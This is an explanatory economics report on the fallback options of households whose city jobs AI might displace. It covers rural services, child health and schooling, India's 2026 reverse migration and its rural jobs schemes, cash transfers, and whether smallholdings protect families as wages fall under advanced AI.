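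Many poor households in cities have no electricity meter of their own and share a landlord's or buy from an informal reseller, so a family leaving a slum may lose less than the average urban household would.

A household that moves from the city to the countryside is less likely to have "safely managed" water, which comes from a protected source at home, is available when needed and is free of contamination. Rural coverage rose from 50% to 60% between 2015 and 2024, while urban coverage stayed at 83%. In many villages people still carry water home. Women and girls do most of this work, and many in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia spend over 30 minutes a day on it, according to UNICEF's *Fast facts* (2025). A bookkeeper who had a tap in the city might therefore take on several extra hours of work a week on top of farming. Nearly all of the 354 million people who still practise open defecation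 live in the countryside.

A displaced office worker needs the internet more than most villagers do, because she may have to use it to look for her next job. Only 32% of people in low-income countries are online. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) put the share among villagers in those countries at 14%, little more than a third of the urban share, though the agency has since revised the underlying estimates.

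Price is usually a bigger obstacle to getting online than lack of signal. A basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries costs 6.1% of average income, three times what the UN considers affordable, while 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network. A freelancer who returns home could keep some online work if she could afford the data and charge a laptop.

### Health care and child deaths

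Clinics and hospitals cluster in towns. In 2015 the ILO estimated that 56% of the world's rural people had no access to essential health care, compared with 22% of urban people. Those figures are old, and China has greatly extended rural insurance since the underlying surveys. In 2025, only 23% of health care facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had basic sanitation, according to WHO/UNICEF's *Progress on water, sanitation, hygiene, environmental cleaning and waste management* (2026), and that count includes city hospitals.

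Distance from a clinic is most dangerous for young children. About 71 of every 1,000 children born in sub-Saharan Africa die before age five, compared with 37 worldwide, according to UNICEF's *Child survival*. Pneumonia and malaria together cause nearly a third of the region's deaths under five, and both can kill within days if parents cannot reach treatment. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) reports that child deaths remain concentrated where good health care is hardest to reach.

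Poverty also has a large effect on survival. In Nigeria, the poorest fifth of households have 91 more deaths per 1,000 births than the richest fifth. A family that loses a city wage and moves to a remote village faces the risks of both poverty and remoteness, though savings and a motorbike reduce them.

City slums can be more dangerous for children than villages. In 2000 the African Population and Health Research Center found that 151 of every 1,000 children born in Nairobi's slums died before they were five, compared with 113 in rural Kenya. The slum rate had roughly halved by 2012. A cleaner living in one of these slums might have made her children safer by moving back to her village, but a bank clerk from a better district would have put hers in more danger.

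### Schools, roads and banks

According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. The Bank hopes AI will help teachers and doctors in places that have too few of them, but most of these AI tools need power and an internet connection. Children whose families leave the city could therefore miss out on any improvements AI brings to schools.

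Rural children also tend to leave school earlier than urban children. UNESCO's 2020 *Global Education Monitoring Report* found that in at least 20 countries hardly any poor rural young women finish secondary school. Many villages have a primary school but no secondary school, so parents must pay for boarding or transport just as their income falls. A teenager close to her final exams may lose more by moving than her six-year-old brother would.

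Access to all these services depends on roads. In 2016 the World Bank used maps and satellite data to estimate the share of rural people in eight countries who lived within two kilometres of a road that stays open all year. It ranged from 17% in Zambia to 87% in Bangladesh. In a Zambian village without such a road, a family may be unable to reach a hospital or sell its maize for part of the rainy season.

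A household that leaves the city loses easy access to banks, but phones have reduced this loss. About 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, according to the World Bank's Global Findex survey. They can receive money from a sister in the capital without visiting a bank. Jack and Suri (2014) found in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* that after a shock such as illness or a lost job, consumption fell by about 7% in Kenyan households without mobile money and did not fall in those with it. Users received more money from more people.

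### Whether village life makes up for a lower income

If people can move freely and villages pay less, village life must offer something else that people value, or everyone would leave. Economists call this balance a spatial equilibrium. Under it, a family moving back to the village would lose income but gain something of about equal value, such as clean air, safety or living space.

Gollin, Kirchberger and Lagakos (2021), in *Do Urban Wage Premia Reflect Lower Amenities?*, compared health, housing quality, crime and air pollution in thinly and densely populated parts of 20 African countries. In almost every country and on almost every measure, conditions were no worse in the denser areas, and many were better. People were also moving towards those areas. Villages in these countries therefore do not appear to make up for low incomes with better living conditions.

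The study could not put a value on living near one's parents, and other evidence suggests that migrants dislike much of city life. Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2023) found in *The Welfare Effects of Encouraging Rural–Urban Migration* that poor Bangladeshis considered working away from home a serious hardship even when it paid, largely because of bad housing. A seasonal labourer who sleeps eight to a room would gain more from a bed at home than an office worker with a flat would.

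Relatives can also provide care that a city family has to buy or do without. A grandmother who minds a baby frees the mother to work, and the mother can look after the grandmother later. According to Down To Earth, the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 warns that when young people leave, old people have less support and their physical and mental health suffers. A daughter who comes home to help her sick father may do him more good than she did by sending money. In the same article, Dhirendra Pal Singh, chancellor of the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, says people will keep leaving because villages severely lack basic infrastructure and the hospitals and schools are in the cities.

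### Schooling and health in past crises

A slump makes school fees harder to pay, but it also makes paid work harder for teenagers to find, so dropping out brings in less money. Ferreira and Schady (2009), in *Aggregate Economic Shocks, Child Schooling, and Child Health*, found that the stronger effect depends on how rich a country is. In the United States, schooling and child health improve in recessions. In poor countries, mostly in Africa and low-income Asia, enrolment falls and more infants die. In Latin America, children have tended to stay in school but their health has usually suffered.

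Moving to a farm probably makes children more likely to drop out of school, because they can help the family by weeding or herding goats even when no one is hiring.

*Education in a Crisis* (Thomas, Beegle and colleagues, 2004) found that during Indonesia's 1998 crisis, spending on schooling fell most in the poorest households. Poor families tried to keep older children in school and spent less on the younger ones, which makes sense if the older children are close to a qualification. Total enrolment held up better than many had feared. Cameron (2009) found that scholarships the government introduced during the crisis reduced dropout from lower secondary school by about three percentage points and had no clear effect on primary pupils.

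A household that gives up a city wage to farm also takes on the risk of harvest failure. Jensen (2000), in *Agricultural Volatility and Investments in Children*, compared regions of Côte d'Ivoire that had suffered extreme weather with regions that had not. In the regions with extreme weather, school enrolment fell by about 20 percentage points and parents became less likely to take a sick child to a clinic.

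Some of the harm begins with the lost job, whether or not the family moves. Duryea, Lam and Levison (2007) followed more than 100,000 children aged 10 to 16 in Brazilian cities. When the father lost his job during the school year, children were more likely to start work, leave school or fail to move up a grade. For 16-year-old girls, the probability of starting work rose by as much as half. Job losses after the school year ended had no significant effect, so existing differences between families are unlikely to explain the results. The contrast also suggests that a few months of savings, enough to last until the end of the school year, could make a lasting difference.

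The share of ill people in Indonesia who sought modern medical care also fell, by about a quarter, during the crisis (Waters, Saadah and Pradhan, 2003). Thailand avoided a similar drop, probably in part because its government was extending subsidised health cards at the time.

Falling incomes can also lead to more infant deaths. Baird, Friedman and Schady (2011), in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, examined 1.7 million births in 59 countries. A 1% fall in income per person was associated with 0.24 to 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, and girls were at greater risk than boys. These figures come from national slumps, in which governments also cut health budgets. If AI displaced clerks while the rest of the economy grew, hospitals might keep their funding and infant deaths could rise much less.

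### Losses that last

A season without wages is painful, but a household can recover from it. Once someone finds work again, the family can pay off a small debt, rent another room and buy another phone. It has city water and power again the day it moves back. Most of the Thai workers who went back to Bangkok after the 1998 slump still had the skills that employers in construction and manufacturing wanted.

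Office skills may lapse faster, particularly if AI keeps changing the work. An accounts assistant who spends three years on a farm would return to unfamiliar software and find that the colleagues who could have recommended her had changed jobs. Evidence from rich countries suggests that losing a long-held job does lasting damage even to workers who don't turn to farming. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at firms making mass layoffs earned about 25% less in the long term than they otherwise would have. Many had been steelworkers or machinists in shrinking trades, and a payroll clerk replaced by software is in a similar position.

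Some families sell their home in the city, which makes it harder to move back. House prices in a growing city may rise out of reach while they are away, and they may already have spent the money from the sale on a well or a debt.

A child's missed schooling is hard to make up. De Janvry, Finan and colleagues (2006) studied poor rural families in Mexico and found that children who left school after a shock were less likely to be enrolled later, so a short crisis could permanently reduce their education. By the time the family recovers, a 14-year-old may be earning, married or embarrassed to sit with younger pupils.

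Hunger in the first years of life also has permanent effects. In *Long Term Consequences of Early Childhood Malnutrition*, Alderman, Hoddinott and Kinsey (2006) followed children in rural Zimbabwe who had lived through war and drought before school age. They estimated that if the typical child had been as well nourished as children in rich countries, she would have been 3.4 centimetres taller by adolescence and completed 0.85 more grades. A toddler whose household can feed itself only in good years risks the same harm, while her parents would probably regain the weight they lost.

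Families can limit these losses by splitting up. If the laid-off parent goes home alone, the children can stay with an aunt in town and keep their school and clinic, and the farm has one extra person to feed instead of four. The aunt then bears part of the cost, and the family needs at least one city wage to pay for books and rent. Many Chinese families instead leave the children with grandparents in the village while the parents work on the coast. When those parents lose their jobs and come home, the children live with them again but lose the money that paid for their schooling.

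## Effects on villages, and what public support can add

When a migrant loses a city job and goes home, his family on the farm loses the money he sent and has one more person to feed. The lost money is usually a bigger burden than the extra meals. Other villagers can lose too, because he competes with them for paid work. Trials suggest that well-run public works and cash payments can make up part of the loss. But fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries receive any social protection benefit, and India's rural jobs scheme, the largest in the world, was barely operating when city workers came home in the spring of 2026.

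### A family budget

Suppose an Indian couple, their daughter-in-law and a grandchild live on a farm that brings in 5,300 rupees a month, the average in the survey from around 2019. Their son works in a city and sends home 6,000 a month. When he moves back, his work adds 600 rupees a month to the farm's income.

| Situation | Family income (rupees a month) | People to feed | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
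| The son works in the city | 11,300 | 4 | 2,825 |
| He loses his job but stays and supports himself | 5,300 | 4 | 1,325 |
| He comes home to farm | 5,900 | 5 | 1,180 |
| He comes home, and the family gets 43 days of public works a year | 6,915 | 5 | 1,383 |
| He comes home, and the family gets 125 days | 8,850 | 5 | 1,770 |

Income per person falls by 58% once he is home. The lost remittance accounts for 1,500 rupees of the drop, and sharing the harvest with one more person accounts for only 145. If he had been sending just 1,000 rupees a month, the lost remittance would account for 250 rupees, and sharing the harvest would make up a much larger part of the drop.

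The last two rows use the average daily wage on India's rural jobs scheme, 283 rupees. Households on the scheme got 43 days of work on average in 2025–26 and are now legally entitled to 125. Even with all 125 days, each member of this family would have 37% less than before.

Some families depend on remittances far more heavily. The Migration Story's *India's LPG crunch sends migrants packing to uncertain future back home* (2026) describes Mantu Mahapatra and his brother, who each sent home up to 20,000 rupees a month from their work in Surat, a textile city in western India. Their family in Odisha has no farmland, and their wives find paid farm work mainly at sowing and harvest. The brothers came home with 50,000 rupees in savings, which Mantu expected to run out within three weeks.

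A larger survey of 397 returned migrants in seven Indian states found a similar collapse in income after the 2020 lockdown (Kaur and Shubham, 2021, *COVID-19 Crisis Through a Reverse Migration Lens*). The share earning less than 6,000 rupees a month rose from 1.5% in the city to 83% after they returned. More than 70% had to use savings or borrow, mostly from relatives and moneylenders. Only 41% relied on farming for a living. The interviews took place during India's second wave of Covid-19, when work was scarce everywhere, so the figures probably overstate what a migrant would lose in an ordinary year.

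### Competition for paid work

Villagers who stay behind tend to earn more when others leave. In *Effects of Emigration on Rural Labor Markets* (2017), Akram, Chowdhury and Mobarak offered bus fares to 5,792 potential seasonal migrants in Bangladesh and varied how many people in each village got the offer. Where the offers were most common, the share of people migrating rose from 35% to 65%. Men's farm wages in the village rose by 4.5% to 6.6%, and the hours of work available rose by 11% to 14%. Farmers who hired labour paid more and made less profit.

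A mass return should have roughly the opposite effect, reducing landless labourers' income and helping the larger farmers who hire them, though there is less evidence for this. Kaur and Shubham report that wages fell in April and May 2020 because so many returnees looked for harvest work, but do not say by how much. Where wages do not fall, as in Kaur's study of 600 Indian districts, labourers would lose days of work instead.

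### Women when the men came home

Pal, Lumba and Saha (2026) studied 100 villages in three northern districts for *Impact of COVID-19's Men's Reverse Migration on Female's Labour Market Opportunities*, published by the Indian non-profit SRIJAN and Azim Premji University. They found that women lost bargaining power in the local labour market when migrant men returned. For the same day's labour, men earned 300 rupees and women 250. Most of the women described their work as *majburi*, or compulsion. Women from the Scheduled Castes had the greatest need to work and the least protection, while upper-caste women faced stigma if they worked for pay.

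The pay gap may well have existed before the men came back, and the lockdown would have cut women's work even if no men had returned. Among households whose income fell, 82.7% blamed fewer hours or days of work. Women also reported more pregnancies, domestic violence and limits on their movement during lockdown. Some said having their husbands home meant more housework, while others said their husbands shared it.

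More than half of the 2,033 households had a man who had returned from the city and not yet gone back, but only about 5% called the return permanent. India's official survey recorded a steep rise in women's farm work over the same years, so women may have been working more with less say over their pay.

AI could produce a different pattern, because women hold many of the clerical jobs most at risk. A daughter who came home would compete mainly with other women for the 250-rupee jobs.

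### Malawi's miners

Returning workers can help a village if they bring enough money. In the early 1970s more than 100,000 Malawians worked in South Africa's gold mines. In April 1974 a plane carrying miners home crashed in Botswana, killing more than 70 of them. Malawi's president stopped recruitment and called the remaining miners back, and nearly all had returned within about two years.

The mines had held back part of each man's wages until he got home, so the miners returned with savings. In *Labor Migration, Capital Accumulation, and the Structure of Rural Labor Markets*, Dinkelman, Kumchulesi and Mariotti used old censuses to compare districts that had received more of this money with districts that had received less. A larger share of workers moved out of farming in the districts that had received more, and the difference lasted for decades. In an earlier paper, Dinkelman and Mariotti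 found that school-age children in the communities with the easiest access to mine jobs ended up with about 5% to 7% more education.

The miners' return is therefore poor evidence that farming can absorb people, since the districts that did well were those where savings helped people leave farming. Malawi's tobacco estates were also expanding quickly at the time and needed workers. A clerk with a large severance payment might open a shop, as some miners did with their savings, but most workers in poorer countries are informal and would get no severance. The Mahapatra brothers had too little saved to start more than a small business.

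### India's return in spring 2026

In early March 2026 Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz after American and Israeli airstrikes, according to Down To Earth. India imports much of its cooking gas, and the government cut supplies to industry to protect households. Factories that burned gas cut shifts or closed. Migrants suffered most, because many had no registered gas connection in the city and bought small cylinders at market prices. A household cylinder with an official price of 913 rupees sold for as much as 4,000 on the black market, and cooked meals went from 40–60 rupees to nearly 100.

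Nobody knows how many people left. In April, Bhushan's *LPG, Energy Crisis Fuels Reverse Migration Again* suggested that the total might still be in the tens of thousands, compared with 10 to 20 million during the pandemic. It also cites media reports that more than 150,000 workers had left Surat in a month, and The Free Press Journal later put the number at around 250,000. Down To Earth's *No MGNREGA safety net for migrant workers returning due to LPG crisis* refers to "millions" but gives no source. Some of the people queuing at Surat's stations in April were probably making their usual seasonal trip home.

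Mohanty (2026), in *Jobs vanish in villages as MGNREGS fades, VB-G RAM G faces delays*, quotes a campaigner in the state of Jharkhand who saw trainloads of workers returning from cities while unusually many villagers left other districts to look for work in the south. The returning workers had arrived in the dry months, when rainfed farms need little labour. Raju Pradhan's family in Odisha plants rice on less than an acre when the monsoon arrives. He expected them to live mostly on rice and potatoes until then, though his children would still get free school lunches.

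### A jobs scheme between two laws

Under a 2005 law, India guaranteed 100 days of paid manual work a year to any rural household that asked for it. Many rural households relied on the scheme, known as MGNREGS, in 2020. The government raised its budget by 55%, and 72% more households sought work in July 2020 than a year earlier, according to Kaur and Shubham.

In December 2025 the government enacted a replacement, VB-G RAM G, but it did not issue the rules for running it before the new financial year began on 1 April. Local officials refused applications for work under either law. In the first half of April the old scheme provided 9.5 million days of work, according to NREGA Sangharsh Morcha's *India* (2026), a statement by a workers' campaign group. That was about 9% of the 105 million days provided in the same fortnight of 2025. The widely quoted figure of 4% compares half of April 2026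 with the whole of April 2025. Wages were also late, with almost nothing paid since 21 January and nearly 100 billion rupees (about $1 billion) owed.

The new scheme started on 1 July, six days after Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Restores Commercial LPG Supplies to Pre-Crisis Levels* (2026) reported that the gas shortage for businesses had ended. Surat's factories were by then short of labour, and an industry leader offered to send buses to bring workers back. Many of those who had gone home may therefore have got through the crisis without any public work.

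The Wire (2026) reports that the scheme provided 76.7 million days of work in its first month, half as many as in July 2025. The number of households using it also halved, to 6.9 million. The ministry put the total at about 90 million days and said that more than 98% of rural households that asked for work had been offered it. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) cites government sources who attributed the drop to a pause in public works during sowing, delays in the changeover and lower migration of labourers from Bihar and West Bengal.

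The pace seems to have picked up after July. Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026) gives a government total of 316.9 million days of work by 24 September. If the count starts on 1 July, the scheme averaged over four million days of work per day from August to 24 September, up from fewer than three million in July. But the old scheme averaged almost five million per day in July 2025. IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) reports a government statement from a month later, which repeated the September total and said 22.3 million households had taken part. That works out at about 14 days per household.

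India's statistics ministry, MoSPI (2026), found that the overall rural employment rate for people aged 15 and over was 55.4% in July, one percentage point higher than a year earlier. That figure includes people who were helping on a family plot because they had no better work.

### Who pays for the new scheme

The new law promises 125 days of work a year instead of 100, and lets public works stop for 60 days around sowing and harvest so that farmers can find labour. The change in funding is bigger, according to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*. The central government used to pay the whole wage bill, but most states must now cover 40% of the total cost. The central government also decides in advance how much each state gets.

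The research group PRS calculated that states would have paid more than six times as much in 2025–26 under the new split (Hindustan Times, 2026), while Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, reports a four-fold rise to 353 billion rupees. Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand have formally objected to the split. Bihar and Jharkhand are poor states that send many workers to cities elsewhere. If those workers returned home because of AI or for any other reason, these states would have to find more money just as their residents lost income.

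The old scheme never delivered its full promise either. Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26* (2026) reports that households have averaged between 38 and 52 days of work a year since 2008–09. The central budget for the new scheme is 957 billion rupees, or about $10 billion. If all 77.7 million households with active job cards claimed 125 days at the average wage, wages alone would cost about 2.75 trillion rupees, nearly three times that budget. Not all of them will, but a guarantee is most useful in a year when far more people than usual claim work.

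### What public works add

Public works help with survival, the last step of the fallback chain. They can also make up for a lack of land, since jobs such as digging ponds don't require owning any. And they make it easier for relatives to share food with a newcomer, because the newcomer brings in a wage.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric payment cards to make the old scheme pay more reliably. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, randomly chose which subdistricts got the cards first. Earnings of households on the scheme rose by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme. Private employers paid more because labourers with a dependable alternative could turn down poor offers. Employment in local businesses also grew, probably because villagers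 had more to spend.

In Malawi, by contrast, Beegle, Galasso and Goldberg (2017) ran a trial of a government public works programme and found no improvement in food security. Households outside the programme may have become slightly worse off. Neither moving the work to the hungry season nor paying workers more frequently helped. The difference from India's results suggests that a scheme has to be large and dependable to do much good. In April 2026, India's scheme was neither large nor dependable.

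Wages for 43 days of work at 283 rupees a day cost about 12,200 rupees ($126) per household, before materials. The work is also a poor fit for an accountant. Mahapatra, who had worked on power looms for 15 years, wasn't sure he wanted to dig ponds. However, Kaur and Shubham mention reports that some graduates joined the scheme in 2020.

Public works in cities could help workers who have no village to go to. Franklin, Imbert and colleagues (2024), in *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium*, studied a programme in Addis Ababa that the government rolled out to neighbourhoods in random order. They estimated that private wages would rise by 18.6% once it covered the whole city. Workers on such a programme could keep looking for better jobs nearby, which is hard to do from a village 30 hours away by train.

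### Cash

Cash can replace a lost remittance. It supports the sharing and survival steps, and families can also use it to buy seed or rent a field. Replacing 6,000 rupees a month would cost 72,000 rupees (about $750) per family each year, or about $75 million for 100,000 families, plus administration.

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. Recipients spent more and owned more, as did neighbours who received nothing, and prices barely rose. Each dollar of aid raised local economic activity by about $2.50, partly because village shops and workshops had idle capacity. Losing remittances may have the reverse effect, with each lost payment also reducing the income of a shopkeeper or a tailor.

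Households may use temporary support differently from support they can count on. In another Kenyan trial, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared payments of about $0.75 per adult a day for two years, the same payments promised for twelve years, and a lump sum of about $500. After two years, recipients of the lump sum or the twelve-year promise had started more businesses than recipients of the two-year payments. For workers whose old jobs will not return, a few months of emergency aid may provide food without helping them start something new.

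Governments would still have to find the families. Informal workers have no employer to report their job losses. Bangladesh tested algorithms that identify poor people from their phone records, but the World Bank describes shortcomings in them.

### Rations that move with the worker

India gives about two-thirds of its people 5 kg of grain each a month. The grain has been free since 2023, and people can now collect it anywhere in the country. This ration provides a little over a quarter of an adult's calorie needs and costs the government roughly 150 to 200 rupees. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues found in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance* that more generous rations raised Indian households' calorie intake and made it less sensitive to jumps in food prices.

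Unlike village support, rations that people can claim in the city let some workers avoid the journey home. Providing them this way costs little extra, since the worker is entitled to the grain anyway. But grain is little help to someone who cannot cook it, as the gas shortage showed. Mahapatra had a gas connection in his village but lacked the local papers to get one in Surat. Bhushan calls India's efforts for migrants since the pandemic patchy and ineffective, and proposes making health insurance and pensions portable as well.

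### How many people have any support

The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* estimates that 52.4% of the world's people had at least one social protection benefit in 2023, but only 9.7% of people in low-income countries did. Worldwide, 16.7% of unemployed people received unemployment benefits. To provide basic health care and income security for everyone, low-income countries would need to spend another 52.3% of their yearly output, which they can't do without outside money. India at least has a scheme whose funding it can debate, but in most of the poorest countries a returning worker has to rely on relatives.

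### Advice and forecasts for farmers

AI can offer farmers cheap advice on what to plant, when to fertilise and how to treat a sick crop. There is more evidence on simpler services that send advice by phone. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the Potential of Digital Development*, combined several trials and found that these services raised yields by about 4%, with benefits roughly ten times their cost. For the family in the invented budget, 4% of farm income is 212 rupees a month, compared with the 6,000 it lost. AI that answers each farmer's own questions might do better, especially for someone who has never run a farm, but the size of the plot would still limit the harvest.

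Forecasts could help returning workers decide whether to plant at all. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, ran a trial in 250 Indian villages and gave some farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers planted less land when the forecast was worse than they had expected, and spent more on seed and other supplies when it was better. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message. A family told in May that the rains will be late could send a son back to the city before spending his savings on seed. Advice and forecasts would do little for the Mahapatras, who have no field to plant.

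## Whether small farms would survive more capable AI

A family that grows its own food could go on eating even if AI drove wages down to almost nothing, provided it kept its land, had enough of it for each person and bought few supplies. Cheap food from automated farms would cut the income of families that sell crops but help the many that buy food, though losing their land would ruin either group. As of late 2026, driverless machines work mainly on large farms in rich countries, so few smallholders compete with them directly yet.

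### Land as a floor under living standards

A clerk whose work AI can do more cheaply has to accept a lower wage or lose the job. A farming family can employ itself. Suppose it has T days of work to use each year, spends F of them on its own plot and sells the rest for a daily wage w:

income = harvest from F days + w × (T − F)

If the wage w falls, the family shifts days from paid work to the plot. If w falls to zero, it works all T days on the plot and lives on the harvest. Its income cannot fall below that harvest, whatever AI does to wages. On the invented plot used earlier, four workers grow 200 baskets a year, or 50 each. If a person needs 40, all four can survive without paid work.

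Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a similar result for workers as a group. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. If a few workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced things the way people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. But competitive markets already put workers where they add most, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it, which means total wages are no lower than before AGI.

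The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If people also need land, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it, and the proof no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise.

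Smallholders already have land they can farm without AGI. Many rural families own no land, and labourers from those families could see their wages fall while landowners collect higher rents.

A family that depends on bought supplies also has less to fall back on. Suppose the four workers grow 200 baskets using fertiliser that costs them 30 baskets, and would grow 130 without it. They now keep 170. If fertiliser tripled in price, they would keep only 110, so they would do better to stop buying it and grow 130. That is 32.5 baskets each, which is not enough to live on.

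A blog post, *wages under superintelligence*, describes how AI could leave all workers with only what they can earn with their "bare hands". If a superintelligence got more out of each unit of capital than people did in every task, it would outbid them for tools and machines. A family that farms with hoes and saved seed already works almost this way, so it has little left to lose compared with a family that relies on an electric pump and a hired tractor.

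### Cheap food from automated farms

If AI and robots made large farms abroad much cheaper to run, food prices would probably drop. The table shows how this would affect three hypothetical families of five. Each family needs 1,100 kg of maize a year, and maize costs $0.40 a kilo.

| Family | Cash left after food, now | If all crop prices halve | If only tomato prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1,500 kg of maize and sells 400 kg | $160 | $80 | $160 |
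| Grows 750 kg of maize and buys 350 kg | −$140 | −$70 | −$140 |
| Sells $600 of tomatoes and buys all its maize | $160 | $80 | −$140 |

The first family will have enough to eat whatever happens, but it could lose half the money it needs for school fees and medicine. The second gains from cheap food because it needs to earn less elsewhere to buy the food it doesn't grow. The tomato growers are in the most danger. If robots abroad become able to pick tomatoes and the price of maize stays the same, the growers can no longer afford enough to eat.

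At least half of African smallholder households tend to buy more food than they sell, so cheaper food would help more of them than it hurt. But many of these households earn their food money by working for neighbours who grow a surplus, and those neighbours would hire less if prices fell, which would offset some of the benefit.

Prices for a single crop can change quickly once a working machine is available. Christiaensen and colleagues describe a harvester for processing tomatoes that reached American farms in the mid-1960s. Within five years, virtually all growers of those tomatoes used it. Over the next 35 years, the labour needed to harvest a tonne fell by 92% and the harvest more than doubled.

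Farmers who adopt better methods can also push down their own prices, since people buy only a little more food as it gets cheaper. Christiaensen and colleagues call this a price treadmill, on which farmers have to keep raising output per worker to make up for falling prices, and the least productive give up. Countries can escape for a while by exporting the surplus or turning it into biofuel, but exporting would be much harder if they had to compete with automated farms.

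Governments could tax imported food to protect their farmers, but that would make food more expensive for everyone who buys it, including city workers who had lost their jobs to AI. Even without a tax, transport costs protect some farmers. In a village a day's drive from the port, the price of imported maize includes the cost of the drive, and local farmers only have to sell their maize for less than the imported maize.

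### Competition for land

AI could make land more expensive, because data centres and power plants take up space and people who get rich from AI may want more of it. This would not harm farmers who own their land, since they could keep planting or rent out the field for more than their crop is worth. It would harm tenants, as well as grown children who need to buy a plot because their parents' land is too small to divide.

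Land rents would not necessarily rise. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a good that machines make ever more cheaply, a fixed stock of something such as land, and everything else. The total rent on land is

rent = k × (M − E)

where M is the economy's resources, E is what goes into making the automated good, and k depends on how much people value land. Take M as 100, E as 40 and k as 1, so that rent is 60. If machines halve the cost of the good and people buy the same amount, E falls to 20 and rent rises to 80. If people buy three times as much, E rises to 60 and rent falls to 40.

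People can eat only so much, so cheap automated food would probably free up money to bid for land. Demand for AI services could grow far more and leave less money to bid for land. Song used AI extensively to derive and draft the paper, and its simulations use invented numbers, so the paper shows what to measure but does not forecast rents.

The model also suggests that families with land but little other income would rent out some of their land. Suppose people split the money they have left after buying the automated good equally between land and ordinary goods. A group that owned 10% of the land but had only 2% of other purchasing power would then use 6% of the land and rent out the remaining 4% to pay for other things.

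Land seizure is far worse for a family than high prices, because the family loses the harvest and gets little or nothing in return. Families who hold land by custom, without a title, are the easiest to evict. Rising rents would give officials and investors more reason to force them out.

### Water, energy and growing families

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that AI's main economic danger is that it could use up land and energy that people need. He gives two precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, cash crops grown for distant buyers are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. Smith expects most governments to step in before AI starves anyone, by limiting its use of resources or taxing its owners.

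Higher energy prices would make diesel more expensive, along with nitrogen fertiliser, which manufacturers mostly make from natural gas. Families that sell crops would suffer most because they tend to buy more of both, and cheap imports could reduce their income at the same time. Subsistence farmers who buy neither would hardly be affected. But even subsistence farmers need water, and a well can run dry if a bigger farm or a data centre pumps from the same source.

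Population growth would make subsistence farming a weaker fallback even without more capable AI. If the rural population grew by 48% on the same land, as in the projection for Africa mentioned earlier, land per person in Jayne's surveys would fall to 0.16 hectares in Ethiopia, 0.15 in Malawi and 0.11 in Rwanda. At average African yields, a person needs about 0.15 hectares to grow enough grain to survive, so Rwandan farmers would need yields almost 40% above that average.

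### If wages fell below subsistence

The floor would matter most if AI pushed wages below what a person needs to stay alive. Matthew Barnett argues in an essay for Epoch AI, a research group, that this is plausible, and puts the chance at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are his guesses, informed by the argument, not model estimates.

Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

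Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labour, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. AGI counts as labour because it can do any job a person can. Companies can keep adding AGI workers and machines but not much land, so each extra worker, human or artificial, has less land to work with and adds less output. Wages fall unless A rises fast enough to offset this.

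Suppose AGI multiplies labour and machines by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same. Wages are then multiplied by 1,000⁻ᶜ, where c is land's share of output. They fall by 29% if c is 0.05 and by 75% if c is 0.2. To keep wages level, technology would have to improve by 41% in the first case and fourfold in the second.

Barnett expects technology to keep pace for some time, perhaps for many years after AGI arrives. But he thinks progress must eventually slow, since growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. AGI removes that limit because it needs only energy and hardware, so the wage could settle at the cost of running an AI that does the same job.

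Under the same formula, multiplying labour and machines by 1,000 raises the rent on each hectare about 700-fold if c is 0.05, and about 250-fold if c is 0.2. No smallholder could expect gains close to these, because the formula treats all land as equally useful, and a remote hillside in Malawi would not attract data centres. But land is scarce in Barnett's scenario, so a family with a field would be much better off than one with only an education.

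Barnett describes a world in which AGIs bid up the price of land until people could not buy enough food with their wages. A family that grows its own food avoids this problem as long as it keeps its land. He also says people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. He is still broadly optimistic about living standards, because people could live on investments, state support or charity.

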